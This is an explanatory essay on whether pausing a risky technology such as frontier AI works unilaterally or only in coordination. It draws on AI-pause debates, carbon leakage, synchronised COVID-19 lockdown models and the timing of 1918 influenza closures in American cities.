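# Pausing a risky technology in one country or in all: what epidemics and past moratoria show

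## What it means to restrict a technology in one place or everywhere

Governments, companies and scientific bodies sometimes pause risky work, such as testing nuclear weapons, altering dangerous viruses or training larger AI models. They do this to gain time, usually to understand the danger better or to build protection against it. Others rarely stop at the same time. What does a country gain if it halts dangerous work for six months while every other country carries on?

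In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate that followed. A pause would give people six more months to research how to control AI systems and to prepare politically, but whoever paused could lose ground. If America paused and China did not, America would make no progress for six months while China moved closer. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on who else pauses, when they pause, and how people use the time. The question returned in 2026 with new calls to slow frontier AI (the most capable current models and the work of building their successors).

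A temporary restriction (a pause, or moratorium) halts or limits an activity until a set date or until some condition is met. It is unilateral when a single country, region or company imposes it without waiting for others, and coordinated when several of them have agreed on its terms. A synchronised restriction starts and ends on the same dates everywhere. Coverage is the share of the relevant people, places, firms or activities that a restriction reaches. Even a treaty among forty countries has low coverage if most of the work happens elsewhere.

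### Dates and triggers

Neighbours can coordinate restrictions without imposing them at the same time if they agree on a rule instead of a date. The rule needs a trigger, a measured condition that starts or ends the restriction. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London modelled such a rule for Britain in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. Social distancing and school closures would begin when intensive care units diagnosed more than 100 new COVID-19 cases in a week, and end when the weekly number fell below 50. In one run of the model, the restrictions were in force about two thirds of the time.

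Two regions following that rule could close three weeks apart. In an invented example, region A has 80 intensive-care cases a week, region B has 10, and both figures double weekly. A passes 100 after one week and closes. B goes from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 160, so it closes after four weeks. With a common date, either B shuts its schools over 20 cases because A needs to close, or A waits for B and has 1,280 cases a week by the time it acts. The Imperial team favoured local triggers because local epidemics are not perfectly synchronised. It estimated that local policies could work as well as a national one while being in force slightly less often.

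A trigger can also count cases in other countries. If A and B agree to act when their combined total passes 100, the common rule makes both close on the same date, after one week. In *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe*, Ruktanonchai, Floyd and colleagues (2020) distinguish between thresholds set for a whole region and countries that watch only the cases inside their own borders. The choice matters whenever infection travels between A and B.

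A pause on a technology can also have a trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for AI developers, uses a failed safety test. When a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work until adequate precautions are in place.

A restriction can end on a set date or when a condition is met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but developers who expect a restriction to lapse can use the time to prepare to speed up. A condition such as expert agreement that the risk has fallen tracks the risk more closely but is much harder to verify. Some proposals use both. In 2019 leading gene-editing scientists called for a global moratorium on heritable changes to human DNA and suggested that five years might be appropriate,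 as MIT Technology Review reported in *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). In the text reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the scientists explained that they did not mean a permanent ban. Countries would allow no clinical use for a fixed period and afterwards allow it only under certain conditions, and each country would keep the right to decide for itself.

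### How a restriction in one region loses effect

When an activity is restricted in one place, it or its effects may reappear where the restriction does not apply. This is called leakage, and climate economists have measured it most carefully. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the fall in emissions inside them. Production can shift to places with weaker rules. Less obviously, lower demand in the acting countries can reduce the world price of fuel, which leads other countries to burn more.

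Leakage of this kind does happen, but it is usually partial. In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025) estimated it for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median rate was about 3% and the average 14%, so for every 100 tonnes cut at home, typically 3 were emitted abroad instead, and far more in a minority of cases. Small open economies and heavy industries such as basic metals had the highest rates. It is unclear whether leakage would be as limited for other technologies, since a research team is easier to move than a steelworks. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories based in countries that had not paused, in some cases without moving abroad. The carbon figures are not evidence for or against that prediction.

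Even if the restricted activity does not move elsewhere, harm can still arrive from outside. A town that has stopped transmission of a disease still receives infected visitors. With AI, the exposure could be total. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories on the assumption that a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Under that assumption, a laboratory that stops removes only its own contribution to the danger.

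Rivals may also overtake a leading developer that pauses alone. Pausing uses up its lead, which is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer. Finke assumes, on existing trends, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month American halt would cut that lead to one month. Some participants in the 2023 debate concluded that a leader should pause just before AI becomes dangerous and for slightly less than its lead. *Pause For Thought* concedes that the leader may not know when that moment is or how long its lead is. A reciprocal pause is different because, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) observes, neither side concedes progress to an advancing rival.

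One party's restraint can weaken the others' reasons to join. Once the leader has stopped, the danger to everyone is somewhat lower, the others can more easily get there first, and the leader can no longer offer to stop in exchange for a matching promise. In Gan's model, each of three laboratories keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. In the illustrative calibration, a laboratory deciding for itself would accept another month of delay only if that month added about 33 times as much safety as a common rule would require. A voluntary pledge to go at the common pace therefore does not hold, because each signatory gains by speeding up again.

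The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* goes further and calls pausing a dominated strategy, one that a rational actor would reject however dangerous it believed the technology to be. Gan's model does not support so strong a claim. In the model, the danger restrains a laboratory acting alone, though far too little, and its rivals may slow down or speed up in response. If the laboratory slows only slightly, its rivals slow down when the commercial prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up when the prize is comparatively small. In the calibrated model, if one laboratory slows all the way to the common pace, its rivals slow part of the way.

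### How it can keep effect

Leakage is one kind of spillover, the effect of one jurisdiction's policy on outcomes in another. Spillovers can also be beneficial. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary entry on forest conservation, mentions good practice spreading beyond a project's area. Policies also spread between governments, and political scientists distinguish four mechanisms: learning from results elsewhere, competition, coercion, and emulation. *The value conflict between freedom and security* applies these to COVID-19. Many countries closed schools in 2020, but national pandemic plans already provided for that, so similar closures do not prove that governments imitated each other. The plans did not provide for closing borders, so the spread of border closures is better evidence of imitation.

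A restriction also has more effect abroad when other countries depend on the country that adopts it. A country that makes essential equipment can refuse to sell it, and one with a large market can refuse to buy goods made in ways that break its rule. *Pause For Thought* predicts that a ban on chip exports would slow AI work in a country that stays outside a pause, though only until that country's own chips are good enough. Gan notes that laboratories' published findings reach foreign rivals, and it seems to follow that a leader who stops producing such findings also slows its followers a little.

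The place under restriction may be the source of most of the danger. When China closed off Wuhan in January 2020, it restricted the world's main source of infection. According to modelling by Chinazzi and colleagues, summarised in *Assessing the Impact of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions on Consumer Mobility Patterns*, the travel quarantine contributed to a 77% fall in cases exported from mainland China but slowed the epidemic's progression by only three to five days. The essay *America First* (2026) similarly argues that only one country can produce a frontier AI model, so the United States might be able to slow progress by itself. If that is right, an American restriction alone would initially cover nearly all frontier AI development.

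Few advocates of a pause want to rely on one country pausing alone. PauseAI, which *Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes as the biggest activist group in the area, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that includes China.

### The epidemiology

How can a 77% cut in exported cases be worth less than a week? The answer lies in how epidemics grow. The simplest standard model sorts a population of N people into the susceptible, who can catch the disease, the infected, who can pass it on, and the recovered, who can do neither. Write S for the number of susceptible people and I for the number infected. If each infected person has β contacts a day close enough to transmit the disease, and a fraction S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, then

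new infections per day = β × I × S/N

recoveries per day = γ × I

where 1/γ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The outbreak grows while new infections outnumber recoveries. Dividing one line by the other gives the reproduction number, R = (β/γ) × S/N, the average number of people one infected person infects. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it shrinks. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, R takes its initial value R₀ = β/γ.

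R falls when people have fewer contacts, which lowers β, or when fewer people are susceptible. In *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) explain that in simple models an outbreak cannot take off once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. That share is half if R₀ is 2 and about 67% if R₀ is 3, roughly its value for COVID-19. An epidemic left alone continues past that point because so many people are already infected, and with R₀ at 2 it eventually infects about 80% of the population. Vegvari and colleagues also warn that R is a poor guide when cases are few or scattered, because it is an average and small local outbreaks do not follow the average.

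R measures how many people each case infects, while the doubling time measures how fast cases grow. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases in Europe doubled on average every three days before governments intervened, and that a new measure typically took at least nine days to show an effect. Cases could double three times in those nine days, so a government that acted at 1,000 cases a day could see 8,000 a day before it learned whether the measure worked.

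The same arithmetic explains much of the Wuhan result. Cutting the number of infected travellers to about a quarter delays an epidemic by roughly two doubling times, or six days at the European rate.

A lockdown lowers R by reducing contacts. It leaves most people as susceptible as they were, so R goes back above 1 when contacts resume. Walker, Whittaker and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of COVID-19 and strategies for mitigation and suppression*, simulated six months of suppression followed by a return to normal life, and the virus resurged rapidly to a delayed peak. A lockdown delays the epidemic by its own length plus the time cases take to climb back. If six weeks of closure bring daily cases from 8,000 down to 1,000, and they then double every three days, the country is back at 8,000 nine days after reopening and has gained a little over seven weeks. How much the delay helps depends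 on what people do with it. According to *Will the Higher-Income Country Blueprint for COVID-19 Work*, richer countries tried to add intensive-care beds and ventilators, and to build the capacity to test people, trace their contacts and isolate cases. The Imperial team was also counting on a vaccine, which it thought might take 18 months or more.

People compare pausing a technology to controlling an epidemic because in both cases a restriction gains time without removing the underlying danger, and the outcome in one place depends on what its neighbours do. Growth may also compound in both. In Gan's model, AI systems speed up AI research, so the first half of the capability scale takes about fifteen months and the second half about three. A pause might also end in a rebound, as a lockdown can. *Pause For Thought* describes the worry that chips would keep improving during a pause and that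 AI would then advance in one jump when it ended. Testing how far the comparison holds requires evidence from actual lockdowns and moratoria.

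## COVID-19 lockdowns in step and out of step

By the end of March 2020 most of Europe was in lockdown, and governments soon had to decide how to come out of it. The European Commission recommended that they give advance warning before relaxing restrictions. Researchers have used simulations to estimate how much it would matter if one country left lockdown early, or if countries kept closing and reopening at different times. They choose how the virus spreads and how people travel, then simulate the same epidemic under different lockdown schedules. This isolates the effect of timing better than any real epidemic could, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

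### A simulated Europe

Ruktanonchai and colleagues divided Europe into areas of 150,000 to 800,000 people and used phone data to estimate how often people travelled between them. Vodafone's records covered Spain and Italy, and Google's covered most of the continent. From a separate Google dataset, the team estimated that lockdowns had reduced movement by an average of about 65% by early April. In the model, the virus spreads within each area, and infected travellers carry it to others. A lockdown reduces contacts within an area, and travel in and out of it, in line with the drop in movement measured there.

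In the team's first simulations, a single country lifted its restrictions on 15 April while all the others kept theirs for another four, eight or twelve weeks. The team assumed that people in the reopened country still had 20% fewer contacts than before the pandemic, because real populations had stayed cautious after restrictions ended. They dated the second epidemic by the day a quarter of all Europeans had caught the virus. If France reopened four weeks before the others, that day came 35 days sooner than if every country had lifted together (32.3 to 36.8 days in the middle half of the simulations). France's early exit therefore brought the second epidemic forward by more than the 28 extra days the other countries had stayed closed.

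France mattered so much because its lockdown had been strict and its people travel widely. When France reopened early in the simulations, the virus returned to large cities across the continent, whereas an early German reopening sent it to Germany's neighbours first. When a small or poorly connected country ended its lockdown early, the epidemic looked much as it did when no country did. In those runs the second wave came mainly from central Turkey, where phone data had shown only a modest drop in movement and the simulated lockdown left the reproduction number slightly above 1. That area alone kept a resurgence possible even after the whole continent had spent twelve weeks under restrictions. The team warns that the true figures for central Turkey are uncertain. Still, a place whose restrictions are too weak can undo its neighbours' progress even if it never reopens early.

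In another set of 1,200 simulations, countries alternated between three or four weeks of lockdown and the same length of normal life. Either all of them locked down on the same dates, or a randomly chosen half were in lockdown at any given time. Each country spent half its time in lockdown under both schedules, so the difference in results comes from timing. Four cycles of three-week lockdowns ended transmission within Europe in 90% of simulations when countries were synchronised and in 5% when they were not. With four-week lockdowns, ending transmission took two cycles when countries were synchronised and four when they were not.

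The one exception came with only two cycles of three weeks, when countries that were out of step finished the simulation with fewer cases than synchronised ones. Many more of their people had already caught the virus, and their immunity slowed its spread. Staggered lockdowns had still led to a larger epidemic, so a count of current cases on a chosen date can make the worse policy look better.

The simulations leave out infections arriving from other continents, which the team accepts would make zero cases very unlikely in practice. The team therefore interprets the 90% as the chance of bringing cases so low that testing and contact tracing could catch new arrivals before they started large outbreaks. Other simplifications probably make the simulated virus spread too easily. The phone data record flows of people, not individuals, so the model cannot return travellers home after a short trip.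 It also cuts long and short journeys equally, although long ones fell much further. The team ignored differences between age groups, used movement as a stand-in for contact, and had countries reopen on schedule whatever their case numbers. When it varied the reproduction number and the time between one infection and the next, the dates shifted but synchronised lockdowns still did better. That ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the figures of 35 days and 90%.

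### Two regions that take turns

Why should timing matter so much when every country spends as long in lockdown either way? Kortessis, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay of movement and spatiotemporal variation in transmission degrades pandemic control*, reduced the problem to two regions of 5 million people each. The regions differ only in when they restrict contacts. While the disease is still rare, infections in region A change like this:

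daily change in A = r_A × I_A − m × I_A + m × I_B

I_A and I_B are the numbers of infected people in the two regions. The growth rate r_A is transmission minus recovery (β − γ in the earlier notation, minus a small allowance for deaths), so it is positive when A is open and negative when A is in lockdown. The other two terms are the infected people leaving for B and arriving from B. The share of infected people who move each day is m. Region B has the same equation with A and B swapped. Kortessis and colleagues assumed that 0.5% of people move each day but that those with symptoms do not travel, so m is about 0.435%.

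Suppose each region alternates between 20 days of growth at 0.25 a day and 20 days of decline at 0.28 a day. These rates are rounded from the extremes in the paper, where the growth rate varied smoothly instead of switching. Twenty days of growth multiply infections by e^5, or about 148, and twenty days of decline divide them by e^5.6, or about 270. After a full 40-day cycle, a region has 148/270, or about 55%, of the infections it started with, so its outbreak would eventually end if no infections arrived from other regions.

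If the regions open and close on the same dates, movement between them does not change total infections, because conditions are the same on both sides of the border. Infections still fall to 55% of their previous level every 40 days.

If the regions instead take turns, region A reopens on day 0 with 100 infected people, while region B, which has 10,400, goes into lockdown. They swap on day 20.

| | A, border sealed | B, border sealed | A, 0.435% move daily | B, 0.435% move daily |
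|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 | 10,400 | 100 | 10,400 |
| Day 20 | 14,800 | 38 | 25,200 | 240 |
| Day 40 | 55 | 5,700 | 590 | 61,200 |

With the border sealed, the total falls from 10,500 to about 5,760, again a factor of 0.55. With movement across the border, it rises to about 25,400 after 20 days and 61,800 after 40, growing roughly 2.4-fold every 20 days.

The extra infections arise on both sides of the border. About 45 infected people cross from B to A on the first day, when A has only 100 of its own. They arrive just as A reopens, so the infections they start have nearly 20 days to multiply. By day 20, almost half of A's cases trace back to arrivals. Meanwhile, only about 35 people in B remain infected from its original outbreak. But A now has a large epidemic, and about 100 infected people a day cross from there to B, which therefore reopens with 240 cases instead of 38. Most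 of a lockdown's benefit comes from bringing infections very low before the region reopens, and arrivals from an open neighbour prevent that.

The effect disappears at both extremes of movement. If nobody crosses, infections fall, as in the sealed-border columns of the table. If people mix so completely that the two regions always have equal numbers of infected people, half of all infections grow at 0.25 a day and half shrink at 0.28. The average is a decline of 0.015 a day, which over 40 days gives 0.55 again. Only the sealed border is of practical interest, because in this example infected people would have to change regions more than twice a day before mixing alone ended the epidemic. A border closure that stopped five travellers in six would be enough, since the outbreak dies out if fewer than about one infected person in 1,200 crosses each day.

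Katriel (2021), in *Dispersal-induced growth in a time-periodic environment*, proved that the effect does not depend on these numbers. The test uses the highest growth rate among the regions at each moment, averaged over time. If this average is negative, the outbreak dies out however much people move. If it is positive, the outbreak can grow even though it would die out in each region on its own, provided movement is not too strong and conditions change slowly enough. In the example, one region or the other is always growing at 0.25 a day, so the average is 0.25. When the regions close at the same time, the average is −0.015.

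Switching faster gives infections less time to build up in the open region before it closes. If the two regions switch every 10 days instead of every 20, infections fall even when the lockdowns are out of step, though more slowly. Every 20 days they fall to about 86% of their previous level, compared with 74% when the lockdowns are in step.

Katriel also found that an outbreak can still grow when two regions tighten and relax restrictions on the same dates, if the growth rate varies much more in one region than in the other. In Katriel's example, both regions have the same negative average growth rate, but the rate varies six times as widely in one of them. Synchronized lockdowns therefore work reliably only if the regions' restrictions are similar in strength.

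Lockdowns that are too weak to end an outbreak also work less well when regions are out of step. When Kortessis and colleagues modelled weaker restrictions, infections rose by an average of 67% a week when the regions were synchronised and 100% a week when they were exactly out of step. Even modest differences in timing, combined with modest movement between regions, were enough to raise the total number of people who caught the disease.

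Ecologists call this the inflationary effect, and they have observed it in living organisms. *Metapopulations, the Inflationary Effect, and Consequences for Public Health* (Kortessis, Glass and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Matthews and Gonzalez with two populations of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, under changing temperatures. Each population died out when isolated. Connected populations also died out if their temperatures rose and fell together, but they survived if the temperatures were out of step. The effect the equation describes therefore occurs in real populations, though the experiment had no equivalent of governments closing borders or responding to rising infections.

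The same paper also examines the two-region epidemic with restrictions that switch on and off, as in the example above. The longer and stricter the lockdowns, the more infections rose when the regions were out of step. This is awkward for governments because the most burdensome lockdowns lose the most from bad timing. Kortessis and colleagues state that nobody yet knows how much this effect contributed to the actual pandemic.

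### Governments that wait for their own cases

The lockdowns simulated so far follow a fixed schedule, but real governments mostly respond to case numbers. *Interacting regional policies in containing a disease* (Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares different ways of responding. Its simulated population has 140,000 people in 40 jurisdictions of 3,500 each. Each person has about 20 contacts, roughly a fifth of them in other jurisdictions. The disease starts with a single infection and has a reproduction number of 3.5, and people stay infectious for five days. Tests detect no infections in the first three days after a person is infected, and only one in ten after that.

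A reactive government locks down when it detects a case at home. A proactive one also watches cases elsewhere, uses them to estimate how many undetected infections it already has, and locks down when the estimate reaches one. The researchers then replaced four of the 40 governments with lax ones, which wait until they have detected five cases at home. They ran each combination 10,000 times.

| Policy | People infected, per million | Days in lockdown, per person |
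|---|---|---|
| All 40 reactive | 298,911 | 131 |
| 36 reactive, 4 lax | 340,587 | slightly fewer than 131 |
| All 40 proactive | 17,105 | 51 |
| 36 proactive, 4 lax | 91,887 | more than 51 |

When governments watched their neighbours instead of waiting for a case at home, infections fell by a factor of more than 17 and time in lockdown fell by more than half. A government that waits is usually late, because it misses about nine infections for every one it detects, and some of those people have already infected others across the border. After it locks down, recovers and reopens, the disease returns from a neighbour that locked down later, so it spends most of its 131 days in lockdown suppressing the disease again.

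The lax governments covered a tenth of the population, and their threshold of five cases was not especially reckless, since it amounts to 0.14% of a jurisdiction. Yet they multiplied infections more than fivefold when the other governments were proactive, and raised them by about 14% when the others were reactive. The effect was larger with proactive governments because they had nearly contained the disease before the lax ones reintroduced it. Being proactive was still worthwhile, since proactive governments with lax neighbours did much better than reactive governments without them.

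Surprisingly, reactive governments with lax neighbours spent slightly less time in lockdown. Infections spread so fast from the lax jurisdictions that many governments happened to lock down at once. This nearly universal lockdown stopped the disease sooner, but only after more people had caught it.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that careful governments can protect themselves by cutting off contact with lax ones only if all the careful governments do so. If one careful government keeps its border with a lax neighbour open, the infection spreads through its country to the other careful ones.

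Places where the disease spreads slowly also need to be watched, because they can pass it on before anyone knows it is there. If each infected person infects 3.5 others, three rounds of transmission produce about 59 infections, and the chance that tests miss all of them is about 0.2%. If each person infects only one other, three rounds produce three infections, and the chance of missing them all rises to 73%.

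These proactive governments close on different dates, and some never need to close at the same time as others. They do better because each counts infections elsewhere before deciding, much like the neighbours in the earlier example who pooled their case counts. The simulations therefore support sharing information and acting early more than locking down on the same dates. A single authority over the whole population does better still, with only 5,138 infections per million people and about 6.5 days of lockdown per person, even with the same delay in detection and with 5% of people ignoring the rules. However, it knows where the outbreak began and can lock down everyone nearby regardless of borders, advantages few real governments would have.

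Each simulated jurisdiction has the population of a small town, and a lockdown there cuts off all contact, both within the jurisdiction and across its border. No actual lockdown came close to that. Matthew Jackson, one of the researchers, called the simulations "back-of-the-envelope calculations" in *Beyond borders*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. They can show that late reactions leave everyone worse off, but nobody should expect a real country to cut infections by a factor of 17.

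### The case for closing together

The argument for synchronised lockdowns is that each week of closure achieves more. Closing schools and shops for three weeks does roughly the same harm to a country whether or not its neighbours close too. If they do, fewer infected people arrive, the country reopens with fewer cases, and it may need fewer lockdowns afterwards. In the European simulations with four-week lockdowns, synchronised countries needed half as many lockdowns as unsynchronised ones. So even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to agree on dates, provided it expects the others to keep to them.

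The agreement need not include every country. Ruktanonchai and colleagues suggest building it around well-connected groups of countries, since France, Germany, Italy and Poland had far more influence on the second epidemic than most others. Involving fewer countries makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also lets each of those countries spoil it.

A government that cannot get an agreement to synchronise lockdowns can close its border instead. In the two-region model, stopping movement between the regions works as well as synchronising their lockdowns. This helps an island more than it helps a country in the middle of a continent, where goods and commuters cross the border every day. If restrictions are too weak to bring the average reproduction number below 1, neither a common schedule nor a closed border will end the epidemic, though both can slow it.

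Not all simulations find that regions do better by locking down together. Bittihn, Hupe and colleagues (2021), in *Local measures enable COVID-19 containment with fewer restrictions due to cooperative effects*, make a case for letting each region respond to its own case numbers. The disagreement is partly about how much people travel between regions. If few infections cross the border, a common lockdown date mainly forces regions with few cases to close unnecessarily, but if many do, a region that waits for local cases locks down too late. Researchers have measured cross-border effects directly in a few places, but the large estimates of the benefits of synchronised lockdowns all come from models.

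The governors of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut announced a coordinated regional approach on 16 March 2020, according to *To stop a pandemic in its tracks, coordinate across borders* (Walsh, 2021). Four more states had joined by the middle of April. By October, New York was imposing restrictions block by block, which Governor Andrew Cuomo called "COVID whack-a-mole". The University of Florida's *Did COVID-19 prediction formulas miss something?* (2025) uses this as an example of a policy that could in principle spread the virus faster than uniform restrictions, because people travel between open and closed districts, though nobody has shown that this happened in New York.

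In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated what American states might have gained from more coordination. They gave each simulated state an AI adviser that shared information with the others and tested policies in a simulator before recommending one. Between April and December 2020, the simulated states had 39% fewer infections and 27% fewer deaths in total than the real ones. But the advisers also acted earlier than the real governments and could test their plans in advance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from coordination.

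China came closest to a synchronised lockdown on a continental scale. Chen and Fu (2022), in *Highly coordinated nationwide massive travel restrictions are central to effective mitigation*, used data from the internet company Baidu to measure how synchronised the fall in travel was across provinces after Wuhan was closed on 23 January 2020. On a scale where 1 means perfect synchrony, the drop in movement within other provinces scored between 0.77 and 0.98 when compared with the drop in Hubei, the province around Wuhan. Two weeks into the lockdown, movement within most provinces had fallen by more than 90%, and travel between provinces had almost stopped.

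The outbreaks were at very different stages when this happened. Provinces that had received more travellers from Hubei had earlier and larger outbreaks. Chen and Fu estimate that the reproduction number fell below 1 within days in Shanghai and Zhejiang but took a month in Hubei. The common date therefore came early in some provinces' outbreaks but late in that of Hubei, the worst-hit province, and the provinces where it came early benefited most.

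Chen and Fu conclude that coordination was central to China's success. Their data are consistent with that, but can't separate the effect of coordination from that of China's other measures. The provinces closed at the same time, but they also had far stricter lockdowns than most countries ever did and cut nearly all travel between them. In the two-region model, strict lockdowns with so little travel would have ended the outbreaks even if the provinces had closed on different dates.

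## When to act: American cities in 1918 and the case for local timing

American cities closed at different times in the autumn of 1918, unlike China's provinces in 2020. Influenza struck the East Coast first and moved west over the following weeks, and each city, or sometimes its state, decided when to close and reopen schools, theatres and churches. Doctors had no effective vaccine and had not identified the virus. Because the cities acted at different points in their epidemics, their death records are evidence of the effects of timing in real populations.

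### St. Louis and Philadelphia

Philadelphia had its first few cases in late August, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia's *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania*. The early outbreak seemed mostly confined to the Navy Yard, and the city's health director, Wilmer Krusen, assured residents that isolating the sick would be enough. On 28 September about 200,000 people gathered for a parade to sell war bonds, and cases surged within days. On 3 October the state health commissioner ordered places of amusement throughout Pennsylvania to close, and the city also shut its schools and churches. Two days later the city reported nearly 1,500 new cases. The city reopened on 30 October.

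St. Louis had more warning. Its health commissioner, Max Starkloff, had followed the epidemic's spread from Boston and asked doctors to report any cases before the city had its first. The Influenza Encyclopedia's *St. Louis, Missouri* dates the first reports to 5 October, when doctors found seven cases in one family. By 7 October the city had more than 100 cases, and a nearby army camp had 900. The city closed theatres on 8 October and schools on 9 October.

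The figures below come from *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007), which reconstructed the epidemics of 43 cities from census reports, health records and newspapers. Excess deaths are deaths from influenza and pneumonia above the normal number for the season. The paper dates a city's first case to its first reported case or to ten days before its first death, whichever is earlier, which is why St. Louis has a first case in September.

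| | Philadelphia | St. Louis |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 27 August | 23 September |
| Weekly excess deaths pass twice the normal death rate | 25 September | 7 October |
| First closures | 3 October | 8 October |
| Days of restrictions, counting each type separately | 51 | 143 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 at the first weekly peak | 250 | 30 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 over 24 weeks | 748 | 358 |

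St. Louis acted one day after its deaths began to accelerate, and Philadelphia eight days after. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, measured from the first reported cases instead and put the difference between the two cities' response times at about 14 days. That is enough time for the epidemic to double three to five times, an 8- to 32-fold increase in infections.

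Philadelphia's peak death rate was eight times as high as St. Louis's, but its total death rate was only about twice as high. In both cities the first peak came about three weeks after deaths began to accelerate, so St. Louis's peak was much lower but, by that measure, no later.

It is unclear how much of this was foresight. Just before the parade, Philadelphia had only a few dozen known civilian cases, and Krusen had no legal power to cancel it. The Influenza Encyclopedia attributes the city's losses partly to bad luck and to its position on the East Coast. Researchers needed to compare more than two cities to separate the effect of timing from luck.

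### Three studies from 2007

Before 2007, many experts doubted that closures had achieved much. A World Health Organization writing group reported in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* (2006) that social distancing in 1918 did not appear to have dramatically reduced transmission. Its examples included Edmonton in Canada and Lomé in Togo, where influenza spread even though schools and churches were closed and meetings were banned. But the group knew of no research that had looked for partial effects.

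Hatchett and colleagues studied 19 kinds of measure used against the 1918 influenza in 17 American cities. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than cities that did not. Total deaths in the early-acting cities were only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

Markel and colleagues ranked their 43 cities by response time, the number of days between the acceleration of deaths and the first major measure. Response times ranged from 11 days before the acceleration in New York to 35 days after it in St. Paul. The 21 fastest cities had a median peak of 68 excess deaths per 100,000 in a week and a median total of 451, compared with 126 and 580 in the 21 slowest. The faster group's peak was 46% lower and its total 22% lower, close to what Hatchett and colleagues had found.

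The strongest correlation in the study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Cities that responded sooner had a longer interval between their first measure and their peak, with a rank correlation of −0.74 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But a city that closes ten days sooner lengthens that interval by ten days even if closing has no effect. The correlations of response time with peak deaths (0.31) and total deaths (0.37) do not have this flaw, but they are modest and leave most of the variation between cities unexplained.

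In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic in U.S. cities*, Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities and estimated how far each city's measures had reduced transmission. The measures worked best in San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City, where they reduced transmission by up to 30–50%. But the measures cut total deaths by only about 10–30%, and often had very little effect because cities introduced them too late and lifted them too early. The results also suggest that people reduced their contacts on their own when deaths were high, so official orders probably did not cause all of the reduction in transmission.

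### What happened when cities reopened

In late October the mayor of St. Louis, under pressure from businesses and clergy, wanted to lift the bans. Starkloff's medical advisers refused until new cases fell below 150 a day. The city began reopening on 13 November, and infections kept falling for two weeks. On 27 November the city recorded more than 700 new cases in 24 hours, half of them in children. Starkloff closed the schools again, banned gatherings and kept children out of shops and theatres. He lifted most of these restrictions on 20 December, once new cases had fallen below 125 a day.

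Many other cities also had a second peak, but Markel and colleagues found none that came while the first set of measures was still in force. Deaths typically fell after a city imposed restrictions and rose after it lifted them. Comparing a city with itself over time is in one way better than comparing it with other cities, because its population, climate and hospitals stay the same. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because cities tended to keep restrictions until the first wave had subsided, so a second wave could only begin after they reopened.

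Hatchett and colleagues found that cities that held down their first wave were at greater risk of a large second one, because more of their people were still susceptible. Philadelphia had few cases in January, when influenza returned to most American communities, because so many residents had already caught it. Strong measures did not guarantee a low death toll. Bootsma and Ferguson found that San Francisco and Kansas City were among the four cities most successful at reducing transmission, yet the two cities had 673 and 580 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 500 across all 43 cities.

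American states had a similar experience in 2020. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* (Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage, 2020) reports that stay-at-home orders lasted about 50 days on average. California, Florida and Texas avoided a severe first wave but were reporting record numbers of new cases by the end of June. New York had closed late and suffered badly in April, but it was not reporting record numbers at the end of June. Immunity may have contributed, but New York also kept its order for 68 days, compared with 27 in Florida and 29 in Texas.

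### How far to trust the comparison

The main difficulty is that the slow cities were mostly in the Northeast, which influenza reached first, when officials had the least warning. In the data from Markel and colleagues, 13 of the 18 cities that took more than a week to respond were in the Northeast (counting Baltimore and Washington), compared with 3 of the 21 that responded in less than a week. Anything else that made the epidemic worse in the Northeast could therefore look like an effect of delay. The team found no link between death rates and a city's size, density, age distribution or sex ratio, but that does not rule out other regional differences.

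Minneapolis and St. Paul are neighbours, which makes them a better comparison. Both had their first case on 21 September. Minneapolis imposed its first measures on 12 October and had 267 excess deaths per 100,000, while St. Paul waited until 6 November and had 413. But Grand Rapids, Michigan, did not act until 17 days after its deaths accelerated, and it had the lowest death rate of the 43 cities.

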